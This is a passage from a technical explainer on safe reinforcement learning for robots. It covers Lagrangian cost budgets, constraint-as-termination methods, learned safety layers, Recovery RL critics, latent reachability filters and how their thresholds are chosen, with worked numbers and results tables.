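$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

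The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each change in $\lambda$. When the measured cost exceeds the budget, $\lambda$ rises and the next policy update gives more weight to the cost. When the cost is below the budget, $\lambda$ falls, and it reaches zero if the constraint makes no difference to the best policy.

### A few rounds in numbers

As an invented example, suppose a robot can walk at any speed $v$ up to 2 metres per second. Its reward is $20v$, its cost is $10v^2$, and the budget is 10, so the best permitted speed is 1 metre per second. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the policy maximizes $20v - 10\lambda v^2$, which gives $v = 1/\lambda$, or 2 metres per second if that is lower. The multiplier starts at zero, and $\eta$ is 0.05.

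| Round | Multiplier | Speed (m/s) | Cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 40.0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 4.4 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 6.7 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.9 | 1.00 |

The final multiplier is also the amount of reward that one more unit of budget would add. Here, raising the budget from 10 to 11 would increase the reward by about 1.

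If a heavy load doubled the cost at every speed, the correct multiplier would be 0.71. A weight fixed at 1 would then make the robot use only half its budget. An engineer who specifies a budget can keep the same one when the load changes, but the robot has to retrain.

The learning rate still matters. With $\eta = 0.1$ in the same example, the cost keeps swinging between about 8 and 12 after eight rounds. Real training is also messier because the algorithm only partly improves the policy before the multiplier changes again, and both critics contain errors.

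When Achiam and colleagues tested this kind of update, it usually ended with a policy that met the constraint, but it often over- or under-corrected on the way. In one task, the cost was close to its limit until the robot learned to run, and then the multiplier could not rise fast enough to keep the cost down. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept simpler robots within budget but could substantially reduce their reward.

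A common refinement borrows from industrial PID controllers. The ordinary update adds up past violations. The refined one also responds to the size of the current violation and how quickly it is changing, which helps damp the swings. *LOCU* (2026), a study of learning with several constraints, still uses Lagrangian methods with such updates as baselines.

Achiam and colleagues' own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization, calculates a new multiplier at every update instead of adjusting the old one. It approximates how small changes in the policy will affect reward and cost, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within budget. If there are none, it only reduces the cost.

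They also proved a limit on how far one update, before practical approximations, can exceed the budget:

$$J_C \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\rho}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ limits how much the policy may change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.01$, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The guarantee is therefore loose, although the cost stayed close to its limit in the experiments.

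### Minimizing effort with a floor on performance

Bohez and colleagues, at DeepMind, gave an early demonstration of the Lagrangian method against bang-bang control. They reversed the usual roles of reward and cost, so that the robot minimized its effort while keeping its task reward above a floor. The combined value of an action became

$$\lambda\,\big(Q_r(s,a) - \bar V_r\big) - Q_c(s,a),$$

where $\bar V_r$ is the floor, expressed as a discounted total. The multiplier now applies to the reward, so it rises while the robot is doing its task badly. Training begins by concentrating on the task and turns to saving effort once performance reaches the floor. The floor also prevents the robot from saving effort by doing nothing.

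An untrained robot cannot do its task, so $\lambda$ can grow very large early on and make training unstable. Bohez and colleagues therefore divided the combined value by $\lambda + 1$, which limits its size without changing the balance between reward and effort.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, making a humanoid stand, and making it walk. The reward per step could not exceed 1, and the method required an average of at least 0.9. They measured effort as the size of the commanded force. For comparison, they trained one policy with no effort penalty and another with the benchmark's original reward, which includes a fixed bonus for gentle commands. The results below cover the last half of each run, because swinging up or finding balance at the start requires large forces in any case.

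| Task | Floor on reward | No effort penalty | Fixed bonus for low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Reward 0.998, effort 0.013 | Reward 1.000, effort 1.459 | Reward 0.998, effort 0.074 |
| Humanoid standing | Reward 0.998, effort 4.5 | Reward 0.993, effort 37.3 | Reward 0.999, effort 27.0 |
| Humanoid walking | Reward 0.903, effort 21.6 | Reward 0.984, effort 26.8 | Reward 0.990, effort 29.4 |

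On the cart-pole task, the constrained policy still used extreme forces for the swing-up, where they work best, but almost none afterwards. The standing humanoid saved effort by putting its legs closer together. These savings barely reduced the reward.

In the walking task, the reward fell almost to the required minimum of 0.9, because the humanoid could save effort by slowing down and the objective gave it no credit for exceeding that minimum. An engineer who uses this method therefore has to set the minimum at the performance they want, because the robot may deliver little more.

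### A simulated quadruped at a chosen speed

Bohez and colleagues also simulated the Minitaur, a quadruped with two motors in each leg, on rough ground with noisy sensors and delayed commands. The reward was forward speed, and the cost was the motors' electrical power plus a penalty for the legs hitting the body. The robot had to average at least 0.5 metres per second.

They compared this with using four fixed weights on the cost. In one version, the robot earned no extra reward for exceeding the target speed, and in another, its reward for speed had no upper limit.

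| Training method | Speed and power, reward capped at target | Speed and power, reward uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 0.003 | 0 m/s, 61 W | 0 m/s, 55 W |
| Fixed weight 0.001 | 0.63 m/s, 251 W | 1.25 m/s, 775 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0003 | 0.63 m/s, 333 W | 1.24 m/s, 1,557 W |
| Fixed weight 0.0001 | 0.76 m/s, 808 W | 1.24 m/s, 1,656 W |
| Learned multiplier | 0.55 m/s, 143 W | Not applicable |

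Without a cap on the reward, every weight made the robot either stand still or reach the end of the course before time ran out. Capping the reward helped, but the robot still overshot the target, probably because a margin above it reduced the risk of briefly falling below. With the learned multiplier, the robot overshot less and used little more than half the power it used with the best fixed weight that kept it moving.

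At a target of 0.1 metres per second, a fixed weight of 0.001 used less power than the learned multiplier, 104 watts compared with 127, and gave nearly the right speed. But no single fixed weight worked well across the different targets.

The team also trained a single policy for all target speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. It tracked the targets closely, but at 0.5 metres per second it used 361 watts, far more than the policy trained for that speed alone. At 0.6 metres per second, which was outside its training range, it missed the target and used 774 watts.

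### A separate multiplier for each state

Bohez and colleagues replaced the single $\lambda$ with a function $\lambda(s)$ to keep the Minitaur's speed from fluctuating around the required average. The multiplier can then be high in one state and low in another. They assumed that similar states need similar multipliers, which lets a neural network learn the function. The same network also outputs $Q_r$ and $Q_c$.

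The constraint then applies to every state that the robot visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] \ge \bar V_r \quad \text{for every visited state } s.$$

When trained with a single multiplier, the Minitaur alternated between walking slowly on little power and walking fast but wasting power before it settled. With state-dependent multipliers, it followed the target more closely and used slightly less power.

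This condition is stricter than a single average over whole runs, but it does not fix the robot's speed at each instant, because $Q_r$ is a discounted sum of future rewards. At 100 commands a second and a discount factor of 0.99, most of its weight falls on the next second or two, so brief fluctuations can still cancel out. The condition is also impossible to meet in some states. When a pole is hanging down, the robot cannot earn the reward for balancing until it has swung the pole up, so the floor would have to depend on the state as well.

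Bohez and colleagues then trained a real seven-joint Sawyer arm to move a 5-centimetre cube to random positions. At least one of the cube's printed tags had to be visible to a camera 95% of the time, even though obstacles, which stayed in the same places throughout training, blocked part of the camera's view. The policy received only a signal of whether the cube was visible, not the camera image, so it had to learn by trial and error which areas were blocked.

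For about the first 200 training steps, the algorithm put all the weight on visibility. Once the arm met the 95% requirement, the weight gradually shifted to about 80% for reaching and 20% for visibility. After about 2,500 steps, reaching had stopped improving and visibility had stayed nearly constant. The arm had learned to follow the edge of an obstacle and turn its wrist to keep the cube facing the camera.

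Bohez and colleagues give wear as a reason to avoid bang-bang control, but they measured effort and power, not gear wear, motor temperature or breakages. Both walking robots were only simulated, and the constraint on the real arm concerned a camera view.

### An energy budget on a real humanoid

Later projects applied budgets to real legged robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues trained controllers for several of them with both rewards and constraints, and had to tune only one reward coefficient.

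Huang and colleagues used the Lagrangian method to give BRUCE, a 4.8-kilogram humanoid, an energy budget, with the usual setup of maximizing reward under a cap on cost. At a walking speed of 0.1 metres per second, the budget was 60 joules over 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts. For the energy cost, they used the totals from simulated runs instead of a separate critic. Another constraint required the policy to produce mirrored commands in mirrored situations, because the robot walked unnaturally without it.

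The team still had to search for a budget. An ordinary policy used about 100 joules, so they tried budgets from 20 to 100 joules in steps of 20 and chose the lowest that still gave stable walking in a set training time. However, each budget they tried had a physical meaning. The multiplier's learning rate needed little tuning, because rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all brought energy use to about 60 joules.

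On the real robot, the constrained policy used 1.75 watts on average. A policy with a fixed energy penalty used 3.91 watts at a similar speed, and a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot used 9.12 watts. The constrained policy also kept the knees straighter and needed less knee torque, which suggests lighter steps, but the robot's feet had no precise force sensors to confirm this. Each result comes from only ten runs of ten seconds.

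### What an average hides

Even with a perfectly tuned multiplier, a budget for average cost can allow a run with a very high cost. Suppose a robot completes 99 runs with no cost and one run with a cost of 100. Its average cost is 1, so it meets a budget of 1, as does a robot with a cost of 1 in every run.

Treating these robots alike is reasonable if the cost measures gear damage, since their gears wear out at the same average rate, but not if a cost of 100 means a broken leg. The update for $\lambda$ uses only the average cost, so it creates no pressure to prevent the one bad run.

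State-dependent constraints can help if the robot passes through a recognizable warning state. At the start of each run, the expected cost is still 1. If the robot then slips in a way that usually breaks a leg, the expected cost from that state is close to 100, which violates the constraint. But if the robot can't sense any difference between the bad run and a normal one until the leg breaks, a state-dependent constraint doesn't help.

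A risk measure captures the cost of the worst runs instead of the average over all runs. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average cost of the worst runs, up to a chosen fraction of the total. For the worst 5% of the 100 runs, it is $(100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 20$, far above the budget of 1. Achiam and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Yinlam Chow and others that balances reward against risk and learns the multiplier at the same time.

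To use such a measure, a robot has to predict the range of possible costs. A quantile critic can do this by estimating several points in the distribution of future cost, such as the level that only a tenth of runs exceed. *LOCU* uses a quantile-based cost critic for its walking tasks. Rare failures are still hard to predict, because a batch of 100 runs will usually contain no example of a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs.

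### Ending the reward when a limit is broken

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, replaced the budget with limits that the robot should respect at every step. In their method, Constraints as Terminations, breaking a limit reduces all the reward that the robot can still earn in that run. The policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(\prod_{t'=0}^{t} \gamma\,(1-\delta_{t'})\right) r_t\right],$$

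where $\delta_t$ is the probability that the reward stream ends at step $t$. It is zero when the robot is within every limit. Otherwise,

$$\delta_t = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\left(\frac{\text{violation}_i}{\text{largest recent violation}_i},\ 1\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the highest ending probability for constraint $i$.

For example, their 12-jointed quadruped, Solo-12, had a torque limit of 3 newton-metres. Suppose a knee reaches 3.5, exceeding the limit by 0.5, when the largest recent violation was 1 newton-metre and $p_i$ is 0.25. Then $\delta_t$ is 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its reward from that step on. After ten such steps in a row, it keeps about 26% of it.

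The simulation itself continues after a violation, so the robot can learn to recover. The reward must not be negative, or the robot could benefit from breaking a limit to escape future penalties. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, therefore adds a small reward for each step survived and sets any negative total to zero.

A violation removes a fraction of future reward, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. A fixed penalty would become ten times smaller relative to the rewards. The engineer still has to choose $p_i$. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for body and knee collisions and for foot forces above 50 newtons. For other limits, including torque, they raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore first.

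When any violation always ended the reward stream, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot almost always breaks some limit and so never receives useful feedback. With the gradual approach, it exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time on flat ground in simulation. A competing method that used penalties and cost critics exceeded it 8% of the time and earned less reward.

The real Solo-12 then had to climb stairs forwards and sideways, walk up a slope, and climb a 24-centimetre platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. In another version, the team also made the commanded walking speed a constraint. Success rose to 90.6%, but the robot exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time, because following the command now conflicted directly with the other limits.

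Like any limit on single moments, this one suits overloads better than gradual wear. Because $\delta_t$ depends only on the worst violation at each step, smaller violations at the same step don't affect it.

Other teams have since adapted the method. Stępień and colleagues used it to limit foot forces on a Solo-12, and also simulated a full-size humanoid with a limit of 1.5 times its weight. The share of time above the limit dropped from 0.72% to 0.02%, but the humanoid fell more often, in 0.34% of runs instead of 0.02%.

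*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* describes a version in which the ending probability starts to rise at 70% of a limit, before any violation. It also sets separate limits for different parts of the body, since a humanoid must move its legs quickly to balance but can keep its arms still. The torque limit is 4 newton-metres for the arms and 20 for the legs and waist. At 85% of an arm's limit, the ending probability is 37.5%.

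With the new method, a real humanoid's upper-body commands changed 2.5 times more slowly than under a policy trained with smoothness rewards, and its upper-body acceleration was 2.18 times lower. In simulation, a measure of how fast upper-body commands changed fell from 1.63 with the original termination method to 0.83 with the new method without its early warning zone, and to 0.65 with the zone. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the warning zone, probably the separate limits.

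### Training without a reward

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, went further and set the reward to zero. They described the whole task as constraints $g_m$, each of which has to be at least zero in expectation, and trained the policy to maximize

$$\sum_m \lambda_m\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t g_m(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The multipliers now act as the weights in an ordinary reward, but the algorithm sets them. A constraint can limit either an average value or the probability of an event, over the whole run or at a single moment. For a probability limit $p$, the function $g$ is $p - 1$ when the event happens and $p$ when it does not, so its average is negative whenever the event's probability exceeds $p$.

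The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from random poses. At the end of a run, each leg had to be in the right position and the body had to be level. The only restrictions on how it stood up were that it must not fall, hit the floor with its body or swing a hip faster than 2 radians per second.

The multiplier for falling settled early, because the robot quickly learned not to fall. The multiplier for keeping the body level rose at first and then declined, which left more weight for the constraints that were still hard for the robot to meet. The multipliers for leg position, body contact and hip speed kept rising gradually.

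In simulation, policies trained with five hand-designed reward functions all failed to get the robot fully upright, while a policy trained with only the constraints on final pose and falling succeeded. Ishihara and colleagues do not claim that every reward function would fail. With a policy trained on all the constraints, the real robot stood up from all 19 starting poses they tried, without further training.

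Before the team added the hip-speed constraint, the robot's hips reached 8.9 radians per second in simulation, and with the full set of constraints they stayed below 1.7. The robot did not meet every constraint exactly. Its body touched the floor 0.6% of the time, although the limit was zero.

The approach works best for tasks with a clear definition of "good enough". Once a policy meets every constraint with room to spare, the multipliers fall and training no longer pushes it to improve. For tasks such as walking as fast as possible, Ishihara and colleagues therefore suggest combining constraints with a reward.

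### Many constraints at once

A legged robot may need limits on torque, speed, temperature and contact force at every joint or foot. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) argues that Lagrangian and similar methods handle so many constraints badly because they need a value function for each one, and training becomes less stable as constraints are added. It argues instead for Constraints as Terminations, which needs no extra value functions. Chane-Sane and colleagues used that method with more than 60 constraint terms.

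Constraints can also overlap, pushing the policy in nearly the same direction. An algorithm that adds their effects together can then overcorrect for a single problem. *LOCU* tests such nearly redundant constraints, and also a walking task that combines limits on stability, hazard contact, speed and energy.

Huang and colleagues encountered this difficulty when they gave the humanoid BRUCE limits on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance, as well as energy and symmetry. Simulated runs became much shorter, and none of the three algorithms they tried met the self-collision limit. They suspect that a humanoid has less freedom in how it moves than a quadruped because its feet cover a smaller area. The self-collision cost was also much smaller than the others, so the shared critic learned it slowly. The critic received joint angles but not the limbs' positions in space, which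 made collisions between them hard to predict.

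## How does a robot learn which situations lead to harm?

A cost budget influences a robot only through training. After training, the policy sends its commands straight to the motors, and nothing checks whether the next one will knock over a glass. To stop a particular action, the robot must predict what it will lead to. Researchers have trained models to make such predictions from measured signals, records of failures and camera images.

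### Correcting commands with a learned safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, started with harms that show up in a quantity the machine already measures, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. They call this quantity a safety signal. The engineer knows its limit $C$ but not how each command will change it. Dalal and colleagues assumed that the change over one time step depends linearly on the command:

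$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^{\top} a.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the current signal, $c(s')$ is the signal one step later, and $a$ is the list of commands. $g(s)$ lists the signal's sensitivity to each command. A small neural network calculates these sensitivities from the state, because the same command can have different effects in different states. To train the network, the team recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions and fitted its predictions to the changes in the signal.

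The safety layer then takes the policy's proposed command $\mu$ and looks for the closest command that keeps the predicted signal within its limit. With one constraint, the answer is a short formula:

$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{c(s) + g(s)^{\top}\mu - C}{g(s)^{\top} g(s)}\right).$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed command would exceed the limit. If it is zero or negative, the command goes through unchanged.

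Suppose a gripper presses on an object with 8 newtons of force and the limit is 10. The force's sensitivities to the two commands are 3 and 1, and the policy proposes a value of 1 for each command. The predicted force is $8 + 3 + 1 = 12$ newtons, so $\lambda = 2/(3^2 + 1^2) = 0.2$. The corrected commands are 0.4 and 0.8, which reduce the predicted force to 10 newtons. The first command changes more because it has a stronger effect on the force.

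When there are several limits, the layer calculates $\lambda$ for each and applies only the correction with the largest $\lambda$. This is correct only if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since one obstacle is usually the closest.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In some, a ball followed a target inside a box, and in the others, a spaceship flew to a target between walls. Touching a boundary ended the episode. With the safety layer, this never happened during training in ten runs of each task. They also tried a penalty for coming near a boundary, with six widths for the penalized zone, but many episodes still ended with the ball or spaceship touching a boundary. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

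Varied training data mattered more than accurate predictions. When the team repeated a single random action throughout each recorded episode, the network predicted the signal more accurately, but the safety layer worked worse.

The layer predicts only one step ahead, which works for the ball because its commands set its velocity directly. The spaceship's commands set its thrust, so it keeps drifting towards a wall after the thrust reverses. Dalal and colleagues therefore had the layer start correcting 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. This margin is a hand-chosen stopping distance, and a faster or heavier ship would need a larger one. The formula also ignores the motors' limits, so it can produce a command that they cannot carry out.

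### Predicting failure with a safety critic

Some failures have no convenient signal that rises towards a limit. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, needed only a label $c_t$ for each step, equal to 1 if the robot had violated the constraint and 0 otherwise. They used these labels to train a safety critic:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

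If the robot has failed, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is the expected value at the next step, multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. Repeated training updates carry the high values backwards from the failures to the states and actions before them. An episode ends at its first failure, so with $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$ the critic would estimate the probability that the robot ever fails.

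Recovery RL trains two policies. The task policy maximizes reward without regard to safety, and the recovery policy minimizes $Q_{\text{risk}}$. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. The robot carries it out if

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}},$$

and otherwise takes an action from the recovery policy.

The value compared with the threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ is discounted, so it reflects how soon a failure would happen as well as how likely it is. In one task, a simulated robot had to lift a block without toppling others, and the best version of the method used a discount factor of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35. A failure that is certain to happen in six steps then has a value of $0.85^6 = 0.38$, which activates the recovery policy, but at seven steps the value is 0.32, which is too low. A failure with a 50% chance of happening activates the policy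 only when it is at most two steps away. A larger discount factor gives earlier warnings, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, high values spread so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

The task policy also has to learn from steps where the recovery policy took over. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome of such a step as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it, so the task policy learns what happens when it proposes that action. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

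A critic needs examples of failures before it can predict them. The team therefore collected some deliberately, for instance by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on these examples before the task began. Skipping this step made the results much worse.

The Recovery RL paper compares its method with five other methods of learning under constraints, including the Lagrangian method, on six simulated tasks, four involving navigation and two involving lifting a block. Each method's score was its number of successes divided by its number of violations, with one added to each to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. However, a method can score well despite succeeding less often if it violates constraints much less often. In a block task with a moving obstacle, Recovery RL had fewer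 successes than the best alternative.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate, cable-driven arms. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored about three times as high as the next best method over three runs of each method.

The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In the block task without a moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger, but either too late or in a situation that the recovery policy could not handle. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any violation, so the critic had missed the danger. A stricter threshold could catch more of the missed dangers, but it would not improve a poor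 recovery policy.

The critic's estimate also depends on the robot's current skill, because it assumes the robot will keep acting as it does now. The estimated risk of a state can therefore be high just because the robot has not yet learned how to get out of it. The unsafe set does not depend on skill, because its definition assumes the best available actions.

### Learning the unsafe set from images

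Nakamura and colleagues estimated the unsafe set from camera images for tasks such as lifting an open bag of Skittles. The reachability calculation requires a description of the state, a model of how actions change it, and a margin function that marks failures, all of which they learned from data.

The first two come from a world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. Its encoder compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state. Another part predicts the next latent state $z'$ from $z$ and an action $a$. Nakamura and colleagues then trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ on labelled images, so that it is positive for safe states and negative for failures. The remaining step is the usual reachability calculation, with latent states in place of measured ones:

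$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

As before, $\ell(z)$ marks failures that have already happened, and $\max_a V(z')$ covers what follows if the robot takes the best actions. Suppose two blocks are still standing, so $\ell(z) = 0.9$, but are tipping so far that even the best action leads to a value of −0.5. Then $V(z)$ is −0.5, and the state is in the unsafe set although nothing has fallen yet.

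A latent state contains hundreds of numbers or more, far too many to compute $V$ on a grid, so Nakamura and colleagues approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning. They trained inside the world model, starting from recorded images, so the training caused no further spills. It also produced a safety policy that chooses the action with the highest $V$.

To check a proposed action, the filter predicts the next latent state $z'$ and calculates its value $V(z')$. If the value is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. If $V$ were exact, the threshold could be zero. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to leave a margin for errors and delays.

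The first test of the method was a problem with a known answer, in which a simulated car moving at constant speed has to steer around an obstacle. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter also classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

In the simulated task of lifting a green block from between two red ones, they compared the latent filter with a safety critic that used nearly the same recursion as Recovery RL. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier, and they ran each one from 50 starting arrangements of the blocks.

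| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked over a red block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving the critic's threshold prevented three more failures in 50 runs but left most of the runs unfinished. The latent filter prevented more failures without stopping the task. The table includes only one threshold for the latent filter, so it may also be sensitive to the threshold.

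For the real task, Nakamura and colleagues recorded a Franka arm handling the bag 1,300 times. Most of the recordings contained random movements, and 150 were demonstrations in which sweets spilled. Labelling took one person about two and a half hours, because they only had to mark the frame where a spill first became visible in each recording.

The team then deliberately trained an unsafe policy from demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, and often lost about 85% of them. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. A second policy, trained to hold the bag safely, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

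These spill counts don't show whether the robot lifted the bag. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found that once the original filter's safety policy took over, it kept the sweets in the bag but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. They replaced the switch to this policy with a control barrier function based on $V$, which corrects the proposed action only as much as necessary.

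This required two changes in training. The team trained a smoother $\ell$ from the same labels. A classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed", which had left the value function $V$ nearly the same for all actions until just before a failure. With the smoother $\ell$, the filter could compare actions earlier. The team also trained $V$ on actions from the task policy, because the safety policy alone rarely produced the movements that the filter would have to evaluate. On the real arm, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from 38% to 80%.

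Other projects have extended latent filters to new constraints and robots. The original filter has a fixed definition of failure, so a new constraint requires a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that also takes an image of the situation to avoid, so a user can change the constraint while the robot is running. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* reports tests on a real humanoid, with the filter running on an external graphics card.

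### Checking the next second of movement

A robot can also predict the outcome of a short movement and classify it as safe or hazardous without calculating $V$. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a policy that can predict images of the results of its actions. The policy proposes 16 commands at a time, or about a second of movement. A small network then estimates the risk from the commands, the robot's state, and the current and predicted images. If the risk reaches a threshold, the robot retreats a short way and the policy proposes a new movement. Shan and colleagues trained the network on about 25,000 labelled examples, 7,392 of them hazardous.

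In 400 simulated trials on four tasks, the check reduced the number of trials with a hazard from 108 to 39, while task success rose from 78.5% to 81.8%. A geometric collision check that had the exact shapes and positions of all objects blocked about the same share of movements.

| Check | Trials with unwanted contact | Trials with a dropped or falling object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 |
| Geometric | 11 | 49 |
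| Learned | 14 | 25 |

The geometric check was slightly better at preventing contact, but it did not account for whether a grip would hold. On a real arm, in situations set up to cause accidents, the learned check reduced hazards from 43 to 6 in 60 runs.

The check looks only one second ahead, so it can accept a movement that leads to an accident later. This happened in 12 of the 39 simulated trials that still had a hazard. In principle, the recursion for $V$ has no such cutoff, although errors in the world model add up over longer predictions.

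### What each method needs

The three main methods need different information from people, and they learn different things from it.

| Method | What people supply | What the robot learns | Data in one experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | A measured signal and its limit | How commands change the signal | 1,000 episodes of random actions |
| Recovery RL | A failure label for each step | How likely failure is, and how to avoid it | 20,000 steps, 363 of them failures |
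| Latent filter | Images with failure labels | A latent state, its dynamics and the unsafe set | 1,300 recordings, 150 of them demonstrations of spills |

The safety layer needs no examples of damage, but someone must know what to measure and what its limit is. Motor temperature could be a suitable signal, because many robots measure it and manufacturers specify a cut-off. A fall or a toppled block is easier to label than to define by a measured limit. Recovery RL can also take images as input, as it did on the surgical robot. In its block task, it worked nearly as well with 1,000 recorded steps as with 20,000. The latent filter also needs a world model, which takes more data, but it can then test dangerous actions in that model without carrying them out on the robot.

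None of these methods is well suited to gear fatigue. With a discount factor of 0.85, a failure 30 steps ahead has less than 1% of its full weight, but a gear may take millions of steps to break. Camera images also do not show a crack inside a gearbox, and a label that appears only when the gear breaks comes too late to protect it.

### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold stops more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Shan and colleagues measured this trade-off in 160 simulated trials. In their system, a lower threshold is stricter.

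| Risk threshold | Movements blocked | Trials with a hazard | Retreat time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.1% | 12.5% | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 5.4% | 8.1% | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 9.8% | 5.6% | 3.2 s |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 prevented hazards in seven trials and added about 18 seconds of retreating for each of the seven. Lowering it again to 0.30 prevented hazards in only four more trials and added about 56 seconds for each of the four. Those 56 seconds are well worth spending to avoid breaking a gripper, but may not be to avoid dropping a plastic cup.

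Most alarms were false, even though the predictions were fairly accurate, because hazardous movements were rare. In the 400-trial test, the policy proposed 9,936 movements, of which 178 were hazardous. The check blocked 146 of the hazardous movements (82%) and 520 of the safe ones (5.3%).

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the robot does next. In this system, the robot retreats for about 1.4 seconds and tries again. A false alarm is more serious for a humanoid that responds with a protective fall, because it could turn a stumble into a fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a new safety critic with the fall predictor from *SafeFall*. On flat ground, the new critic missed 8.0% of failures and gave about 30 steps of warning, while the *SafeFall* predictor missed 16.8% and gave 12 steps. The new critic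 also raised more false alarms, which matter less when it guides training than when it triggers a protective fall.

An engineer can set the filter's threshold by choosing what share of harmful actions it may miss, rather than by trial and error. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, did this with conformal calibration, a statistical method. They collected 598 hazardous actions that the filter had not been trained on and ranked them by predicted risk. They set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, so that a new hazardous action has at most a 2% chance of scoring below it and being missed, provided that it comes from the same distribution as the 598.

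The guarantee holds even for a poor filter, but a poor filter has to block more safe actions to meet it. Mootz and colleagues compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that only the camera could detect. The first filter used the latent state of the ordinary world model that planned the ball's movements. The second used a version of this model also trained to predict the safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels.

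| Hazards the filter may miss | Safe actions blocked, ordinary world model | Safe actions blocked, world model with safety labels | Safe actions blocked, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

The ordinary world model's latent state contained almost no information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues tested this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter that used this latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. When the world model was also trained on safety labels, the filter told the scenes apart in only 10% of pairs. The filter with the separate encoder did so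 in 86%.

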